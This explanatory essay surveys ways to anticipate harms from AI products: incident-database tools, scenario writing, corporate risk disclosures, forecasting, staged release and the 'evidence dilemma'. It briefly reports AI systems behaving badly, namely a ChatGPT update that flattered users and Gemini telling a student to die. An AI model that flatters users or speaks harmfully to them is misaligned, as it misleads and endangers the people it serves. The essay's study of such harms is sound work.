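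*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows developers reports of past AI failures while they work. It takes the instructions a developer has written for a language model and finds news reports on similar subjects in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A language model also suggests who might use the product, who else it might affect and how these people might be harmed. The developer can edit these suggestions or add others.

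First, 42 people who build AI prototypes listed the possible harms of a tool that shortens emails. They then examined a different product with Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide. Finally, they listed the possible harms of a tool that summarises articles, again without help. People who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference.

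Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged how likely and how severe the harms were. The average ratings did not change significantly, so participants seem to have produced more ideas of the same quality. If so, they would anticipate more real harms but also raise more false alarms, and about the same share of their warnings would prove correct.

The raters also barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Such ratings would give a developer little help in deciding which of 20 imagined harms to fix first.

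Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to make that choice easier by ranking precedents. The user describes a product, and a language model categorizes it by features such as technology, field and users. Tang and colleagues categorized 2,034 past incidents in the same way. RiskLens scores each incident on the categories it shares with the product and on similar wording, then shows the five with the highest scores. It also writes scenarios in which something similar happens with the new product, and suggests precautions.

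For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens selected an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only wording selected one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. GPT-4o, the language model used as judge, preferred RiskLens's selection in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons involving products from the following 20 months.

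The test on later products again measured only relevance. Tang and colleagues did not check whether the products went on to cause harms like those in the chosen incidents. GPT-4o judged the results and had also supplied the ratings used to train the formula, so a high score partly reflects how well the formula fits GPT-4o's preferences. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50, which is some reassurance.

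The same data might allow a stronger test. Tang and colleagues had 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents that entered their collection after that. They could look for the products, or close equivalents, among the later incidents.

All three tools also depend on what people have recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor that groups news reports automatically and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Only 47 came from the AI Incident Database, where Farsight finds its precedents. Someone designing a product for children would get a very different impression of the dangers from one source than from the other.

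### Writing scenarios

Precedents are less useful for a product unlike any before it. Kristian Hammond, who directs the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern University, suggests two alternatives in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*. One is to change an assumption about the business. If Facebook charged a subscription, for example, it would have no reason to keep people on the site all the time, so the risk of addiction can be traced to the way the company makes money. Hammond already knew about that risk, however, so the example doesn't show that the method can forecast unknown harms.

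Hammond also suggests asking likely users, such as journalists for a newsroom tool, to write scenarios with good and bad outcomes. They know the work and can see where a tool might damage it.

Language models can write scenarios too. AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, starts with a description of how an organisation plans to use an AI system. A language model then generates examples of how the system's failures could harm different groups of people. According to Wang and colleagues, its evaluation consisted of interviews with responsible AI researchers. Interviews can show whether professionals find the examples useful, but not whether the harms occur.

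*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) combines a language model with the judgement of ordinary people, who may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. It starts with kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, and turns each into a short scenario about diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Participants and a language model then mark the likely harms to each group involved.

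ECHO produces a grid that links biases to harms for each group. In hiring, a grid might link training data drawn mostly from men's applications to lost jobs for women and worse recruits for the employer. The expected harms differed between biases and between medicine and hiring, so the grids are more informative than a single checklist. But these are people's expectations, which can be consistent and still wrong. ECHO also starts from faults in a system, so it would be of little use for an image editor that undresses people because users ask it to.

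Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether AI helps groups brainstorm. In ten workshops, 54 participants considered either a companion chatbot or software for allocating donor kidneys. Some drew a Futures Wheel. They wrote in the middle that the product had become mainstream, then added three rings of consequences, each following from the one before. Others imagined what a particular person affected by the product would see, hear, think and feel.

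AI assistance improved ideas about the companion chatbot on measures such as plausibility and uniqueness. It helped little with kidney allocation, where participants needed deeper expertise. Newer models may do better.

In the Futures Wheel exercise, participants added a direct consequence only if everyone in the group found it plausible, a rule that may matter as much as the software. The rule removes wild ideas, but it could also remove a correct warning from a lone specialist. In August 2023, a group of engineers might well have rejected Østergaard's suggestion that chatbots could feed delusions.

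### What companies disclosed before things went wrong

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared advance warnings with harms that occurred. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about their material risks, including those from AI. The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and matched them with AI incidents recorded since 2016. They used a standard list of 24 types of risk and did most of the sorting with language models. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

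The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 44.8% of cases. In half, they mentioned it neither before the incident nor in their next filing. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after.

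The 44.8% is a kind of hit rate, but it does not measure how well companies foresaw harm. Companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, so one could foresee damage to Turkish journalism and leave it out. The matching was also generous. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, which falls well short of a forecast.

The method also can't count false alarms, because it starts from incidents that happened. A company that mentioned all 24 types of risk every year would score 100%, but its disclosures would be uninformative. Something similar seems to have happened with cybersecurity. After regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure, and the link between disclosures and later breaches weakened. The share of large American companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023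 to 72% in 2025, so the hit rate will probably improve even if companies get no better at foreseeing harms.

### Probability forecasts

Forecasters need a question that somebody can later answer, such as "Will fact-checkers label more than 1% of the election posts they review as AI-made?" Organisers ask several people for probabilities, combine them and score the forecasts once the outcome is known.

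A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Organizers of public forecasting tournaments have asked more about what AI will be able to do than about its social harms, and none seems to have published graded results for harms. The results on abilities are not encouraging. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a low probability was unreasonable, but both groups also underestimated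 progress on several standard tests.

The World Economic Forum's experts erred in the other direction before the 2024 elections, but their risk ranking can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probabilities.

AI systems can also make forecasts, much faster and more cheaply than people. Better models often make better forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an important exception to this pattern when they instead asked models for a range of possible values, such as how much money a civilisation in a strategy game would have many turns later. The games were new, so the models could not have seen the outcomes in training.

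Merrill and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between the models' capability and their accuracy. For the nearest date it was 0.67, so the more capable models tended to do better, but for the most distant date it was −0.42, so they tended to do worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation stayed positive.

The problem arises in series that grow faster and faster but may then stop growing. More capable models recognised the growth sooner and projected it further, so their highest estimates were far too high when it stopped. In simulated epidemics that an intervention brought under control, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. It was 0.61 when steady growth was followed by a similar fall, so falls alone did not cause the problem.

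The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

Scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question can miss errors about the scale of a harm. Suppose an app later receives 2,000 reports of abuse. One forecaster had given a 90% chance of more than 1,000 reports and thought 3,000 was a plausible high figure. Another had given 95% and thought a million was plausible. The second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.0025 against 0.01, where lower is better), but would have led the company to hire far too many moderators.

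Some AI harms are growing this way. If the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos grew at the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, it would reach about 910,000. That projection might follow the trend exactly and still be useless for planning.

The more capable models did better again when told which country's COVID-19 figures they were looking at, so these results are not a reason to prefer weak models. Naming the subject did not help with hyperinflation, however. Anyone using AI to forecast harms should ask for a range as well as a probability, and score both.

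### Staged release

A developer who can't predict a harm may still be able to catch it early. In a staged release, the developer gives a product to a small group, measures what happens, and gives it to more people only if the results are acceptable. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For a staged release to be a safeguard and not just a marketing schedule, it needs a list of harms to watch for, a limit for each, and somebody with the authority to stop the release.

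The evidence on staged releases so far consists of individual cases, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-2 over nine months. Nobody seems to have compared staged releases with similar products released to everyone at once. Monitoring also catches only what the developer measures. OpenAI's trial of a ChatGPT update that flattered users, for example, showed mainly that they liked it.

Counting incidents is not enough either, because a product that more people use can cause more incidents even if it becomes safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares estimated harm with use in two periods. In its example of chatbots and self-harm, estimated incidents rose but use rose much faster, so estimated harm per use fell even though the total grew. A full account would also subtract any harm that the product prevented.

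### A worked example

A hypothetical chat app with 100 million users is about to add an AI feature that answers messages in the user's style when they are busy. The figures below are invented.

If the developer searched incident records, they would quickly find cases of impersonation. Fraudsters already pose as a son or daughter who needs money, and a criminal who hijacked an account could now use the app to do this in the owner's style. The developer would also find cases of chatbots exposing private conversations and mishandling messages from people in crisis.

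The records would be less likely to show what happens when people don't know that software is replying to them, because earlier chatbot cases mostly involved people who had chosen to talk to a machine. Someone in distress might write to a close friend and receive a cheerful automatic answer. If this became common, people might stop trusting any reply that sounded like a friend.

Forecasts can help a company estimate how much money a safeguard would save users. Suppose criminals already use hijacked accounts on the app to commit 20,000 frauds a year, with an average loss of $1,000. Forecasters give a 30% chance that the feature will lead to 10,000 more frauds a year, which would cost users another $10 million. The company could switch off automatic replies for a week after somebody logs in on a new phone, and expects this to prevent two thirds of the extra fraud. The expected saving is 0.3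 × ⅔ × $10 million, or $2 million a year.

The company can use this forecast to estimate how much the precaution is worth, which it can't do with a list of precedents. But forecasters answer only the questions they are asked, and nobody would have asked about the friend in distress. The 30% is also a judgement about how criminals will respond to a new tool, and Gates got that kind of judgement wrong about spam.

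In a **staged release**, the company might first give the feature to 10,000 users for a month. If the extra fraud affects one user in 100,000 each month, there is a 90% chance that the trial will contain no cases. With a million users, the company should expect about ten cases. But if only one victim in 20 reports the fraud, there is still a 61% chance that the company will receive no reports, so it would have to search for suspicious accounts instead of waiting for complaints.

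The trial could reveal the problem of the friend in distress if the company surveyed the people who received automatic replies as well as those who sent them. It would probably miss harms that take a year to develop or appear only when nearly everyone has the feature. Criminals may also ignore a feature that 1% of users have and exploit it once it reaches the rest.

### How far ahead to look

All of these methods become less reliable the further off the product is. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, within limits, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

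Critics of this kind of work say that discussing what powerful AI might do means agreeing, at least in part, with companies that profit from the belief that AI will be powerful, and so may feed the hype. They also say that time spent on future dangers may distract from people whom AI is harming now, and that such predictions are often wrong, partly because forecasters assume that a technology's design determines its effects. Lazar accepts that this has happened, and gives the predictions about filter bubbles as an example.

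Lazar proposes considering only futures within a "technological horizon", meaning futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. The aim is to identify features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out.

Lazar's main example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. They may stop improving, come to use computers as well as people do, or far surpass people. Whichever happens, companies will release them into an economy that a few large platforms already dominate, so agents could concentrate power further. Designers can work to prevent that without knowing how capable agents will become.

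Lazar thinks conditional claims about powerful agents cannot plausibly add to the hype. But they might, since readers may remember the agents and forget the "if". Lazar's reply to the objection about distraction is stronger, because critics would need evidence that concern about future harms reduces concern about present ones.

Conditional claims are also harder to check. Most would reach step 3 of the four-step scale, and if the condition never comes true, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. Lazar's best evidence that they help is that discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared, which Lazar credits to researchers who exposed the bias early and proposed remedies. That may be correct, but the damage would also be less than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. The fall in conspiracy videos on YouTube is ambiguous in the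 same way.

The horizon is also hard to locate. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow, brittle skills. Yet Weidinger and colleagues had already written about fraud and misplaced trust in chatbots by extrapolating from existing models, which supports Lazar's approach. More controversially, Lazar suspects that even AI that could transform every part of society lies within the horizon, because developers will probably build it with methods like today's and release it into a recognisable world. Anyone who doubts either assumption should also doubt detailed accounts of the harms such AI would cause.

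### The evidence dilemma

Even careful efforts to anticipate AI harms usually leave governments with weak evidence. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads for governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" and discusses it again in its second edition (February 2026). AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime.

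Whether it is better to act now or wait for more evidence depends on how much harm would occur in the meantime. Suppose a harm has a 17% chance of being real, and a precaution costing $10 million would prevent it entirely. A government can pay now, or wait a year until it knows for certain. If it waits, it pays only if the harm is real, but in that case people also suffer the first year's losses.

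If the first year's losses would be $20 million, waiting costs an average of 0.17 × ($20 million + $10 million), or about $5 million, and is the better choice. If they would be $80 million, waiting costs about $15 million, and the government should act now. The two options cost the same when the first year's losses are about $49 million. The faster people adopt a product, the stronger the case for acting early.

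The calculation optimistically assumes that the question can be settled within a year. Researchers have argued for much longer than that about how social media affects teenagers.

A staged release can reduce the harm done while a developer gathers evidence. If only 1% of users have the product, the first year's losses might be about 1% as large as under a full release. But this doesn't work for harms that appear only at scale, or for a model whose weights anyone can download, which the developer can't take back.
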